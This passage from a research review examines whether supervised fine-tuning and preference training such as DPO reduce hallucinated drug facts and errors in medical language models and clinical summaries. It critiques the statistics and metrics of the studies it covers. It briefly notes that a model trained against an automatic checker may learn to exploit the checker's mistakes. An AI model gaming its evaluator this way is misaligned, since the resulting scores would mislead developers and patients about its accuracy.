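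Medical training appears to have made the problem worse in at least one case. When Mo and colleagues replaced the beginnings of real drug names with invented ones, Qwen2.5-7B treated 36.1% of the resulting names as real medicines, while Meditron3-7B, a medical version of the same model, treated 71.2% as real. Meditron3-7B and another medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, often accepted even wholly invented words. A plausible reason is that medical training examples nearly always discuss real drugs, so they give a model little training in rejecting fake names.

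### Fine-tuning on facts a model does not know

SFT can encourage guessing more directly. Suppose the training examples include the dose of an obscure drug. If the model learned that dose in pretraining, SFT mostly teaches it to give the dose when asked. If it didn't, the easiest way to imitate the example is to produce something that looks like a dose. After many such examples, the model may do the same for other drugs whose doses it never learned.

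In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, on multiple-choice questions. They arranged the data so that the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were split equally between B and C, while those to familiar questions were spread evenly from A to D. On new questions, the model's answers shifted towards B and C as the questions became less familiar. When the training answers to unfamiliar questions were also spread evenly from A to D, the model's guesses were spread evenly too.

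Developers can use the same tendency to teach a model to abstain. In a trivia test, Kang and colleagues changed the training answers to unfamiliar questions to "I don't know", and the model began to give that reply to unfamiliar test questions. When they instead changed the answers to the same number of randomly chosen questions, the model abstained about equally often on familiar and unfamiliar ones.

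Reinforcement learning had a similar effect, and there the outcome depended on the scoring. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model guessed. When abstaining scored zero, the model increasingly abstained as questions became less familiar. The arithmetic explains why. If $p$ is the chance that an answer is correct, the expected score for answering is

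$$2p - 3(1-p) = 5p - 3$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than 0.6, so under the more lenient rule a model scores best by abstaining whenever it is less than 60% likely to be right. Under the harsher rule, abstaining is never better than guessing. Preference pairs could create the same incentive to guess if the chosen answer always gives a specific dose and the rejected one always admits uncertainty.

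Training on unknown facts can also damage what a model already knows. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues studied this with PaLM 2-S, a Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They asked the model each question many times and called a fact unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on separate questions.

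The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and most of the harm came late in training, once it had learned them. With half the examples unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% once the model had learned every example. Training only on unknown facts was much more damaging. Accuracy on questions the original model had answered reliably fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after the full training. The damage also spread to unrelated types of question.

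Stopping training early avoided most of this harm, and so did removing the unknown facts. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown facts with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It made far fewer false statements than the model that answered everything, but it answered only about 36% of all the questions correctly, compared with 43%.

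Later work suggests at least two ways that learning new facts could cause errors elsewhere. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that learning a new fact makes its answer more probable even in unrelated contexts. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue instead that new facts interfere with old ones when their subjects have similar names. They repeated the 2024 experiment with small Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. Accuracy on facts the models already knew fell by about 15 points from its peak, but remained stable when the training data contained no unknown facts.

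To test their interference explanation, Kaplan and colleagues taught a model 10,000 invented facts about which country a place belongs to. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. The realistic names reduced accuracy on known facts by 10.3 points, compared with 2.1 points for the codes. Both sets were equally new to the model, so a general habit of guessing wouldn't account for the difference. Guessing may still explain the results of Kang and colleagues, who looked mainly at questions the model couldn't answer. Drug names resemble one another by design, so interference could be a particular problem in medical fine-tuning, although Kaplan and colleagues did not test drugs.

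Adding a penalty for moving away from the outputs of an earlier copy of the model prevented most of the loss. It cut the fall from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new facts. On Alpaca, a more ordinary set of instructions and answers, the same penalty cut the fall from 7.4 points to 1.7. The reference model in DPO also limits how far a model moves from an earlier copy, so DPO might offer some of the same protection. The 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues left the effect of DPO to future work.

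In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the cause by editing the training answers. Before fine-tuning Qwen3 4B, they repeatedly questioned it about each claim in those answers and deleted the claims it couldn't consistently recall. To compare the resulting model with one trained on the original answers, they asked both to write short biographies of 500 people.

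| | Original answers | Edited answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claims supported by Wikipedia (%) | 36.0 | 56.2 |
| Number of supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| People the model declined to describe | 4 | 252 |

Training on the edited answers made the model more reliable but much less informative. Some of the edited answers had become refusals, which alone could have caused the change, so Becker and colleagues ran another experiment in which every training set contained the same number of refusals. When the model could recall all the claims in its training answers that depended on factual knowledge, 51.8% of the claims it generated were correct, compared with 39.5% when it could recall half of them and 39.1% when it could recall none. Removing only some of the unfamiliar claims may therefore achieve little.

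They also tested published versions of OLMo 3 7B from before and after its preference training. The share of supported claims in its biographies rose from 30.7% after SFT to 45.7% after DPO, and the number of supported claims rose from 4,638 to 5,230. The model also declined to describe 200 people after DPO, up from nine, which probably explains much of the improvement in the percentage. On a second test with a wider range of subjects, the supported share fell slightly, from 77.9% to 76.6%. The results are encouraging but mixed, and they don't separate the effect of preference training from that of the data used at that stage.

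### General and medical models compared

Medical fine-tuning covers several kinds of training, including continued pretraining on medical papers and training on clinical questions and answers. *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) compared three medical models with three general ones on 200 real questions from patients. Three judge models scored every answer from 0 to 5 for the harm it could cause if the patient acted on it, in six categories that included dosing instructions and overconfident assertions.

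The average overall risk hardly differed across the six models, ranging from 1.24 to 1.43, and the medical ones had no clear advantage. The changes within categories were more noticeable. The table shows the medical model's average score minus the general model's, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Medical model (general model) | Dosing language | Mentions of high-risk drugs | Overconfident assertions |
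|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B (Mistral-7B) | −0.083 | −0.154* | +0.195* |
| OpenBioLLM-8B (Phi-3.5-mini) | −0.169* | −0.086* | +0.255* |
| Med42-8B (Llama-3.1-8B) | −0.125* | +0.020 | −0.093 |

BioMistral and OpenBioLLM, which were further pretrained on medical text, made more overconfident assertions, but Med42, which was trained on clinical instructions, did not. Doshi suggests that the first two models picked up the confident style of medical papers. That is plausible, but three pairs of models are too few to separate the effect of the type of training from the effects of other differences between the models.

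The comparison between OpenBioLLM and Phi-3.5-mini is especially weak. OpenBioLLM has 8 billion parameters and is based on Llama 3, while Phi-3.5-mini has 3.8 billion and a different architecture, so any difference between them could predate the medical training. Without this pair, only one comparison shows an increase in overconfidence, and only one shows a significant decrease in dosing language.

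The judge models also differed in what they rated as overconfident. Their agreement was 0.31 for overconfident assertions and 0.71 for dosing language, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-4o-mini's ratings showed no increase in overconfidence for BioMistral, and Claude Haiku 3.5's showed no significant increase for OpenBioLLM. Doshi had not yet compared the judges' scores with clinicians' ratings. Each of the six models tested answered every question only once, and all were small, so the results may not apply to leading models.

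The judges scored potential harm regardless of whether the answer was correct, so less dosing language doesn't mean fewer wrong doses. When a patient asked about oral treatment for scabies, Phi-3.5-mini recommended 200 micrograms of ivermectin per kilogram of body weight, with a maximum of 300 micrograms. At that rate a 70 kg adult would need 14,000 micrograms, so the maximum makes no sense. OpenBioLLM named ivermectin without giving a dose and scored zero for dosing risk. It would also have scored better than a model that gave the correct dose.

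An answer that gives no dose can still be sensible. When a patient asked about stopping Prozac, Llama-3.1-8B suggested reducing the dose by 20–25% every three or four days. Med42 gave no schedule. It told the patient to consult their healthcare provider and warned that stopping suddenly could cause withdrawal symptoms.

Doshi also reports a "hallucination rate" for 50 of the questions and found almost no correlation between it and the risk scores. But that rate is the share of physician-chosen essential points that an automatic checker could not find in the answer, so it mostly measures omissions. A model could include every essential point, add a false dose and still get a perfect score, so the comparison can't show whether medical fine-tuning made the models' drug facts more accurate.

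## Has preference training made answers to medical questions more accurate?

Preference training can make a small model's closed-book medical answers more accurate if the training pairs favor the more accurate answer. The size of the gain depends heavily on which model it is compared with. None of the main experiments reported results for drug doses separately.

### Ranking answers by their facts

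Tian and colleagues ran the founding experiment in 2023, using the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 1 and Llama 2, Meta's first two generations of open models. Half of the experiment covered biographies, and the other half covered 200 common medical conditions. The team automated every step because paying people to label the pairs of answers would have been slow. In an earlier study, professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes to check one short biography.

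1. GPT-3.5 wrote six questions about each condition, such as "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?" The team used 150 conditions for training and kept 50 for testing.
2. Llama 1 answered each question six times from memory, in a short paragraph. The sampling was random, so the answers differed.
3. A small Llama model, fine-tuned for fact-checking, scored each answer by the share of its claims that the relevant Wikipedia article supported. This scoring method, FActScore, came from earlier research.
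4. Six answers make 15 possible pairs. In each pair, the answer with the higher score became the chosen one, and the team dropped ties. The 900 training questions could therefore yield up to 13,500 pairs.
5. The team first fine-tuned the model on all the sampled answers, good and bad, and then ran DPO on the pairs.

The second version based its scores on Llama 1's consistency instead of on Wikipedia. Both versions needed the scores only during training, so the finished model answered questions without consulting anything.

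Each label covers a whole answer. Suppose one answer about migraine gets nine of its ten claims right but doubles the dose of ibuprofen, while another gives the right dose but gets only seven of ten right. The first answer would be chosen, and DPO would make the wrong dose more likely. Across thousands of pairs, wrong doses should still appear more often in rejected answers than in chosen ones, but the signal about any particular dose is weak.

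The table shows Llama 2's results on the test conditions. A claim counted as correct only if it was supported and relevant to the question.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | Correct claims per answer | Incorrect claims per answer | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 11.75 | 6.75 | 63.5 |
| SFT, then DPO with Wikipedia scores | 12.53 | 3.47 | 78.3 |
| SFT, then DPO with consistency scores | 11.41 | 4.80 | 70.4 |
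| Llama-2-Chat | 9.63 | 5.50 | 63.6 |

DPO with Wikipedia scores cut the number of incorrect claims almost in half. The model also made slightly more correct claims, so it did not improve merely by saying less. The gain was smaller for Llama 1, which went from 63.0% to 70.7%.

The consistency scores worked less well. They made both models more accurate, but Llama 1's accuracy rose only slightly, to 64.2%. After training, Llama 1 made more correct claims but also more incorrect ones (6.88 per answer, up from 6.31).

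Some of the improvement was possible without preference training. Tian and colleagues also tried inference-time intervention, which shifts a model's internal activity towards patterns associated with true statements as it writes. This raised the SFT version of Llama 2 to 73.0%, nearly two-thirds of the gain from DPO, but barely helped Llama 1. Llama 2 evidently contained some information about which claims were true but didn't use it in its ordinary answers. That fits the idea that preference training helps most when a model has learned the right answer but often gives another one.

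### Which comparison gives the 40% figure?

The paper's headline figure for medical questions is a 40% cut in the error rate, from 36.4% of claims for Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had already trained on human preferences, to 21.7% for the tuned model. The tuned model came from the base version of Llama 2, which the team had first fine-tuned for this kind of question, rather than from Llama-2-Chat.

When Tian and colleagues applied the same DPO method to Llama-2-Chat itself, they reported that accuracy rose only from 63.6% to 68.2%, which cuts the error rate by about 13%. The improvement may have been even smaller. The paper also reports an average of 9.38 correct and 5.25 incorrect claims after this training, which gives an accuracy of 64.1% and almost no change in the error rate. One of the published numbers must be wrong, but either way the error rate fell by much less than 40%.

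The smaller figure is more useful to anyone hoping to improve an existing chatbot, since nearly all chatbots have already had some preference training. One possible reason for the weak result is that the medical answers in the pairs came from Llama 1. If Llama-2-Chat makes different mistakes, the pairs would contain few examples of them.

The table also suggests that ordinary preference training did little for medical accuracy. Llama-2-Chat answered 63.6% of questions correctly, almost the same as the SFT model. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. But human preferences are an unreliable guide to truth, and *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) notes that annotators often prefer fluent or confident answers even when they are wrong.

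### Did people agree with the automatic scores?

A model trained to score well on an automatic checker may learn to exploit the checker's mistakes. To test for this, Tian and colleagues hired people through the study-recruitment website Prolific to check answers from the Llama 1 models against the relevant Wikipedia article. The participants counted the facts in each medical answer and how many were wrong. By their count, accuracy rose from 66.2% after SFT to 83.8% after DPO with Wikipedia scores.

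The human check is reassuring about the direction of the effect but less so about its size. The paper gives automatic scores for that check of 53.4% before DPO and 80.6% after it, but the same two models scored 63.0% and 70.7% in the main results. The answers that people checked therefore seem to have improved much more than those in the full test.

The participants also used the same reference as the automatic checker, so gaps in that reference would have affected both. A true contraindication that the article left out could count as an error in training and lower the answer's score. This could be a serious problem for medicines, because Rayeed and colleagues found only 9.8% of the contraindications they looked for in Wikipedia's drug articles. Training on such scores might teach a model to leave out correct warnings.

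The medical test covered only 50 conditions, all common enough to have a Wikipedia page, and it did not target drug doses. A model could therefore have become much better at listing stroke symptoms without becoming any better at giving correct doses.

### OLAPH and questions about medicines

Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *OLAPH*, came closer to drug facts by including MedicationQA, a set of 666 questions that consumers had asked about medicines. They trained five open models with about 7 billion parameters each. The model under training wrote six answers to each question, and a program gave each answer a score:

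$$\text{score} = \alpha_1(R_1 + R_2 + R_L) + \alpha_2(BL + BS) + \alpha_3(CP - HL)$$

- $R_1$, $R_2$ and $R_L$ measure how many words and phrases the answer shares with a reference answer.
- $BL$ and $BS$ measure how close the two answers are in meaning.
- $CP$, comprehensiveness, is the percentage of essential reference statements that the answer includes.
- $HL$, hallucination, is the percentage of all reference statements, essential or optional, that the answer contradicts.
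- $\alpha_1$, $\alpha_2$ and $\alpha_3$ are weights, and the standard setting for each is 1.

For a question about a missed dose of the weight-loss drug Saxenda, for example, one essential statement is that the patient should not take an extra dose. GPT-4 extracted the statements from reference answers. Experts had written these answers for some questions, including those in MedicationQA, and GPT-4 wrote the rest.

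An answer could earn up to 300 points for shared words, 200 for similar meaning and 100 for factuality. Answers scoring above 200 could become chosen answers, and those below could become rejected ones, so an answer with a false statement could still be chosen if it scored well on wording and meaning. After a round of DPO, the newly trained model wrote new answers, and the process began again.

Jeong and colleagues tested the models on MedicationQA after training them only on the other question sets. The table compares each original model with the same model after SFT and one round of DPO.

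| Model | Hallucination score, before → after (%) | Essential statements included, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 52.7 → 43.6 | 50.3 → 57.7 |
| Mistral | 44.4 → 31.4 | 57.5 → 66.4 |
| Meditron | 57.6 → 38.3 | 45.6 → 63.6 |
| Self-BioRAG | 43.8 → 38.0 | 58.4 → 64.9 |
| BioMistral | 87.9 → 31.3 | 13.7 → 73.1 |

Every model improved on both measures, and BioMistral improved greatly. However, the hallucination score is probably misleading, because the automatic checker likely treated most omissions as contradictions. An answer that doesn't mention a statement neither includes nor contradicts it, so incomplete answers should make the two percentages add up to well below 100. Instead, they add up to roughly 100 in each row, both before and after training, and the totals for the other four question sets range from 97 to 108.

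One of the paper's examples supports this. When asked whether bulging eyes can be corrected, Self-BioRAG at first replied with only a page reference to a medical textbook. That reply contradicts nothing, but its factuality score ($CP - HL$) was −46.67, so the checker must have marked at least 46% of the reference statements as contradicted.

Another example shows that a high factuality score can mean little for drug interactions. A patient taking the antihistamine Zyrtec asked whether it was safe to add hydroxyzine, another antihistamine. After two rounds of DPO, Mistral's answer scored a perfect 100. The answer misspelled hydroxyzine six different ways and warned against combining it with a class of antidepressants, but it never mentioned Zyrtec or answered the question.

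In the study's most informative experiment, Jeong and colleagues trained BioMistral with the factuality weight $\alpha_3$ set to zero and the other weights at 1, then compared this model with the standard version on questions that medical experts had answered.

| | Factuality score after SFT | After one round of DPO | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality weight 0 | 33.5 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
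| Factuality weight 1 | 38.2 | 81.2 | 86.5 |

Without the factuality weight, the score for word overlap with the reference answers rose from 22.3 to 51.2. The answers sounded more like the experts' but did not score higher on factuality. Both versions used the same training method, so the difference almost certainly comes from what the preference pairs rewarded. Self-BioRAG showed the same pattern.

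The team also scored the answers with FActScore, which they had not used in training. SFT lowered this score, but it then rose substantially over three rounds of DPO. This is better evidence than the hallucination score that the answers contained fewer false claims, since FActScore checks the content of an answer. It doesn't show whether the false claims that disappeared were about doses, side effects or something less important.

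### SFT and DPO on clinical tasks

Studies that compare a trained model only with its untrained original can't separate the effect of DPO from that of SFT. Savage and colleagues took the best SFT version of each model, trained it further with DPO, and tested both versions and the original on five measures.

| Task and measure | Llama 3 8B: original / SFT / DPO | Mistral 7B v2: original / SFT / DPO |
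|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and treatment questions, accuracy (%) | 7 / 28 / 36 | 22 / 33 / 40 |
| Summaries, rating out of 5 | 4.11 / 4.21 / 4.34 | 3.93 / 3.98 / 4.08 |
| Choosing who should answer a patient's message, F1 | 0.55 / 0.58 / 0.74 | 0.49 / 0.52 / 0.66 |
| Judging a message's urgency, F1 | 0.81 / 0.79 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.87 / 0.85 |
| Recognising urinary tract infections, F1 | 0.63 / 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.73 / 0.97 / 0.97 |

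F1 runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a model for finding the right cases without raising false alarms. (For Mistral's 0.52 after SFT, the paper's main text has 0.58.)

The first row is the most direct evidence on closed-book accuracy. The 410 test questions came from medical licensing exams, but the team removed the multiple-choice options, so the models had to produce a diagnosis or treatment themselves. At least two physicians marked each answer, and they agreed 97.2% of the time. DPO raised accuracy by eight percentage points for Llama 3 and seven for Mistral, and both gains were statistically significant.

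More training alone probably doesn't explain these gains. Savage and colleagues set the length of each run at the point where error on separate examples levelled off, so further SFT would probably have added little. But the advantage over SFT may not extend to models that interpret medical images, for which *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the gains from existing DPO methods were often indistinguishable from those of matched SFT.

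DPO also made no clear difference to how well the models recognised urinary tract infections. The criteria for this task were explicit, and SFT had already brought both models close to a perfect score. DPO took roughly two to four times as much computing time as SFT.

The study is good evidence that DPO can make small models choose better answers, but none of its five measures counted hallucinations, so it doesn't show how often those models invented drug facts. The physicians accepted an exam answer if it was equivalent to the answer key or equally good, so a model could in principle name the right treatment, add a wrong dose and still be marked correct. After DPO, both models still got at least 60% of these questions wrong.

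### A wider margin with little gain in accuracy

In *MedLLM*, Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) show that DPO can optimize its training objective without making a model much more accurate. Their model has 0.1 billion parameters, about a seventieth the size of Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned it on multiple-choice medical questions and then ran DPO, pairing each question's correct answer with each of its incorrect ones.

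DPO increased the average gap in log-probability between correct and incorrect answers from 0.10 to 0.54. This means a correct answer went from roughly 1.1 to 1.7 times as likely as an incorrect one. But average accuracy across four tests rose only from 37.0% to 38.4%.

| Test | After SFT (%) | After DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (Indian medical entrance exams) | 33.9 | 34.9 |
| MedQA (US licensing exams) | 26.6 | 28.1 |
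| PubMedQA (questions about a supplied abstract) | 57.9 | 58.2 |
| MMLU (medical subjects) | 29.7 | 32.4 |

Random guessing would score 25% on every test except PubMedQA. Most of the gains are about as large as the variation between training runs (0.6 to 1.8 points). The largest gain, on MMLU, is doubtful because one passage in the paper describes the same result as a slight drop.

The average gap between the correct answer and the best wrong one can rise without any change in accuracy. Suppose the correct answer trails by 1.0 on one question and leads by 0.5 on another. If DPO raises both gaps by 0.4, the correct answer trails by 0.6 on the first question and leads by 0.9 on the second. The average gap has risen from −0.25 to +0.15, but the model still gets one question right and one wrong.

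The DPO loss on unseen MedMCQA questions also changed little, falling from 0.69, where it starts for any model, to 0.66 after 2,000 training steps. A developer who looked only at the fivefold increase in the gap would have badly overestimated the benefit.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO made the model better at distinctions it could already make but did not supply missing knowledge. That seems right for such a small model, which has little room to store medical facts. Larger models have more knowledge for DPO to build on, which may be why Llama 3 and Mistral gained seven or eight points. However, those experiments used open-ended questions and different training data, so size may not be the only reason. The MedLLM tests also had the model rank ready-made options, so they did not measure whether it would invent a dose when writing its own answers.

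*MedTrust-RAG* (2025) combined DPO with retrieved medical documents and reports that faulty reasoning on MedQA, as measured by an automatic checker, fell from 57.9% to 43.0%. Because the model could get facts it lacked from the documents, the result is little evidence of how DPO affects facts recalled from memory.

### What laboratories report for current models

The models people use in late 2026 are far more capable than any of those above. In June, a month after the release of GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI reported in *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) that the share of health responses with at least one flagged factuality issue had fallen by 71% in two months. Automatic monitors flagged the possible errors in real conversations, so the figure is more relevant to everyday use than an exam score.

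But OpenAI did not publish the rate itself. A fall from 10% to 2.9% and a fall from 1% to 0.29% are both cuts of 71%, but the remaining risks to patients would be very different. OpenAI also did not report errors about medicines separately. It credits the broader progress to more capable models and to the work of more than 260 physicians, who have reviewed over 700,000 example responses. Researchers use marking criteria based on the physicians' feedback to help measure the quality of answers. OpenAI doesn't say how much of the improvement came from preference training.

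OpenAI also reports scores on HealthBench Professional, its own test of clinical conversations. *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's September 2026 launch announcement, reports 63.4% for the new model and 60.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In OpenAI's own tests, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 52.1%. The Astra figure may need adjusting. According to the change log in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI later corrected the model's HealthBench results after finding a misconfiguration.

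These scores combine several qualities. In the original HealthBench, a language model, GPT-4.1, graded answers on accuracy, communication, following instructions, understanding context and completeness, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A model could therefore raise its score by explaining things more clearly or asking better questions, without getting any more drug facts right.

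The software around a model can improve its answers more than a new version of the model does. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that GPT-5 scored 46.2 on HealthBench Professional and GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 by itself. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, a workspace that can search millions of peer-reviewed sources. Answers written by physicians scored 43.7.

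Before launch, doctors also tried the workspace on 6,924 conversations and rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate, leaving about 28 that they did not. Neither figure measures closed-book accuracy.

Even a closed-book score on drug facts alone would not show what preference training had contributed, because laboratories change many things between models. OpenAI attributes GPT-6 Astra to combined advances in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. The model's system card describes reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason before answering, try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Any of these changes could reduce wrong doses, and reinforcement learning doesn't require preference pairs.

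To isolate the effect of preference training, researchers would need to ask a model the same drug questions immediately before and after that training. Becker and colleagues could make that comparison for biographies because both versions of OLMo 3 7B were available. OpenAI offers the public only the finished versions of its GPT-6 models, so for now only its staff could run the test on them.

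## Has preference training reduced unsupported statements in clinical summaries?

Preference training has reduced unsupported statements in summaries of patients' records, at least in small open models. There is much less evidence that it reduces contradicted statements, such as a dose copied wrongly from the record. Errors in summaries should be easier to study than closed-book errors, because a checker only has to compare the summary with the record. But most researchers have rated the general quality of summaries instead of counting errors, and the one study of preference training that counted errors by type probably covered only 20 patients.

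### Turning corrections into preference pairs

*Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues, May 2026) tested a way to make preference pairs from a model's own drafts, without human labellers. Working from anonymised notes from a Boston hospital, the model summarised a doctor's account of a patient's stay in one paragraph of plain language for the patient.

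1. The model wrote a draft summary.
2. A detector marked the parts of the draft that the notes did not seem to support.
3. The model reread the notes and rewrote the draft. Its instructions were to remove or correct any marked text that was wrong and keep any that was accurate.
4. The team repeated the detection and rewriting until the detector found nothing more or the process reached a fixed limit.
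5. The revised summary became the chosen answer and the original draft the rejected one, and the team trained the model on these pairs with DPO.

The team tried two detectors. MedCat is a program that links words to entries in medical vocabularies, so it can flag a disease or drug that appears in the summary but not in the notes. The other, called MedAlign in the paper, is a language model that follows written guidelines for marking errors. The trained model can write summaries without either detector.

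Clinicians then counted the hallucinations without knowing which model had written each summary. For Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model from 2024, the count fell from 29 before training to 15 after DPO, while SFT on summaries written by doctors raised it to 57. Two clinicians marked each of these summaries independently and settled their disagreements. A single clinician checked the summaries from two smaller models. The count fell from 26 to 13 for Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 15 to 13 for Google's Gemma-3-4B.

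The clinicians' average rating for relevance, which reflects how many key facts a summary includes, rose from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5, so Llama-3.1-8B doesn't seem to have improved by leaving out important information. GPT-5, which the team tested without extra training, had 36 hallucinations but also a relevance rating of 4.08. A fuller summary contains more statements that could be wrong, and the paper doesn't report summary lengths, so raw hallucination counts are a poor way to rank models.

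### Contradictions did not fall

The table divides the hallucinations from Llama-3.1-8B by type. It includes summaries that the untrained model revised, with and without a detector, before the clinicians saw them.

| Version of Llama-3.1-8B | Unsupported medications | Other unsupported statements | Contradicted statements | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | 20 | 8 | 29 |
| SFT on doctors' summaries | 8 | 42 | 7 | 57 |
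| Revision without a detector | 6 | 23 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision with MedCat | 3 | 21 | 1 | 25 |
| Revision with MedAlign | 1 | 16 | 5 | 22 |
| DPO on pairs made with MedCat | 0 | 7 | 8 | 15 |

DPO cut unsupported statements from 21 to 7, but contradicted statements stayed at 8 and made up more than half of the remaining hallucinations.

Under the annotation guidelines, a dose that appears nowhere in the notes is an unsupported medication, while an altered dose is a contradicted statement. The guidelines' example of a contradiction is a pacemaker set to a rate of 40 in the notes and 50 in the summary. A summary that changed 25 mg to 50 mg would belong to this category, which did not improve. There is also little evidence on invented doses, because the original model produced only one unsupported medication. The prompt asked for key events in a single paragraph, so the summaries may have contained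 few doses.

It is surprising that contradictions didn't fall after training, because the chosen summaries used for training probably contained fewer of them than the drafts. Revising with MedCat had reduced contradictions from eight to one. The detector may have contributed little to that drop, since MedCat looks for concepts that are missing from the notes, and a wrong dose next to the right drug introduces no new concept. Contradictions also fell to two when the model revised its drafts without a detector, so the improvement probably came from rereading the notes.

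A likely explanation is that unsupported statements are easier to unlearn, because a model can avoid many of them by learning one general habit, leaving out details that aren't in the notes. Contradictions require a different correction for each patient. Suppose the notes list metoprolol 25 mg, the draft lists 50 mg and the revision restores 25 mg. DPO makes 25 mg more likely after those notes, but the correct dose for the next patient may be 50 mg. The model needs to learn to copy whatever is in the notes, which may take many such pairs. Seethakantha and colleagues similarly suggest that DPO teaches a general preference for factual text, whereas revision responds to specific errors.

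Revision without a detector raised unsupported medications from one to six and unsupported numbers from zero to three. The prompt's instruction to add any important medications missing from the draft may have led the model to add some that weren't in the notes. DPO and revision seem to correct different errors, but the paper doesn't report what happens when the DPO-trained model revises its own summaries.

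### How certain is a fall from 29 to 15?

The paper doesn't state how many summaries the clinicians marked, but its test set, from *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries* (Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues, 2024), contains 20 patients, each summarised by five models. The ratings also suggest 20 patients, because every average that the clinicians gave Llama-3.1-8B matches a multiple of one-fortieth after rounding, as it would if two clinicians had each rated 20 summaries. If they did, hallucinations fell from 1.45 per summary to 0.75.

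The two versions produced 44 hallucinations between them. If training had no effect and the errors were independent, each one would be equally likely to come from either version, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 29 to 15 is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=0}^{15}\binom{44}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{44} \approx 0.05$$

This result is right at the conventional threshold for statistical significance. However, hallucinations aren't independent, because one misreading of a patient's history tends to produce several related errors. Hegselmann's team counted an average of 2.60 hallucinations per summary from a fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, with a standard deviation of 2.39. The variance was therefore about 5.7, more than twice the mean, whereas independent errors would give a variance close to the mean. With the same amount of clustering here, $p$ would be between about 0.15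 and 0.2. Comparing the two versions patient by patient could recover some precision, but the paper gives only totals.

The choice of which result to report may also have exaggerated the gain. Of its DPO models, the paper gives a hallucination count only for the one it calls the best, which had 15. If the team chose that model by its score on the test patients, the improvement would probably be smaller in new patients.

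Other results make a real effect more likely. Across the three models, hallucinations fell from 70 to 41, and none of the models got worse. The drop in unsupported statements for Llama-3.1-8B is also stronger evidence than the overall drop, with $p$ at about 0.01 if the errors were independent. The data on contradictions are too sparse for a firm conclusion, because counts of eight and eight are compatible with anything from a two-thirds fall to a threefold rise.

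Human judgement adds more uncertainty. In the 2024 study, both annotators independently found only 59% of the errors marked in the models' summaries. Counts from different teams can also differ greatly. GPT-4 had nine hallucinations across 20 patients in the 2024 study, a quarter of GPT-5's count in 2026. GPT-5 is newer and more capable, so the 2026 clinicians may well have marked more strictly.

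### Could cleaner examples do the same job?

A fairly simple explanation for the jump to 57 hallucinations after SFT is that doctors often know things about a patient that aren't in the part of the record supplied to the model. Hegselmann and colleagues had two senior medical students check 100 doctor-written summaries against the same kind of notes, and the students found 286 unsupported or contradicted statements. Many were probably true, but a model trained to imitate these summaries learns to include details that aren't in the notes, much as SFT on unfamiliar facts can teach a model to guess. If the 2026 test covered 20 patients, the SFT model averaged 2.85 hallucinations per summary, almost exactly the doctors' 2.86. The close match may be partly a coincidence, since different people did the counting.

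Hegselmann's team showed that SFT works much better with clean examples. They removed or replaced the marked statements in the 100 summaries, then trained one copy of Llama 2 70B on the original set and another on the cleaned set. With the cleaned set, hallucinations across 20 test patients fell from 52 to 31, while the number of missing key facts hardly changed. Unsupported medications fell from nine to one. Like DPO, however, cleaning the examples did not reduce contradicted statements, which went from three to four.

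In one example from this experiment, the notes recorded that a patient took metformin, a diabetes drug. The model trained on the original summaries generated an instruction to increase it to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose that did not appear in the notes. The model trained on the cleaned summaries generated an instruction to continue the same medications as before admission.

Radiology reports have a similar problem. Radiologists often compare an X-ray with an earlier one and write that a finding is "unchanged". *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context* (2025) explains that models trained on such reports without the earlier images learn to hallucinate prior exams, making these comparisons even when they have nothing to compare.

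In *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to discourage hallucinated references to earlier exams. Their model combined an image encoder with a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. They had GPT-4 edit 19,806 chest X-ray reports, rewriting or deleting the lines that mentioned earlier exams. They then used each edited report as the chosen answer and the radiologist's original as the rejected one.

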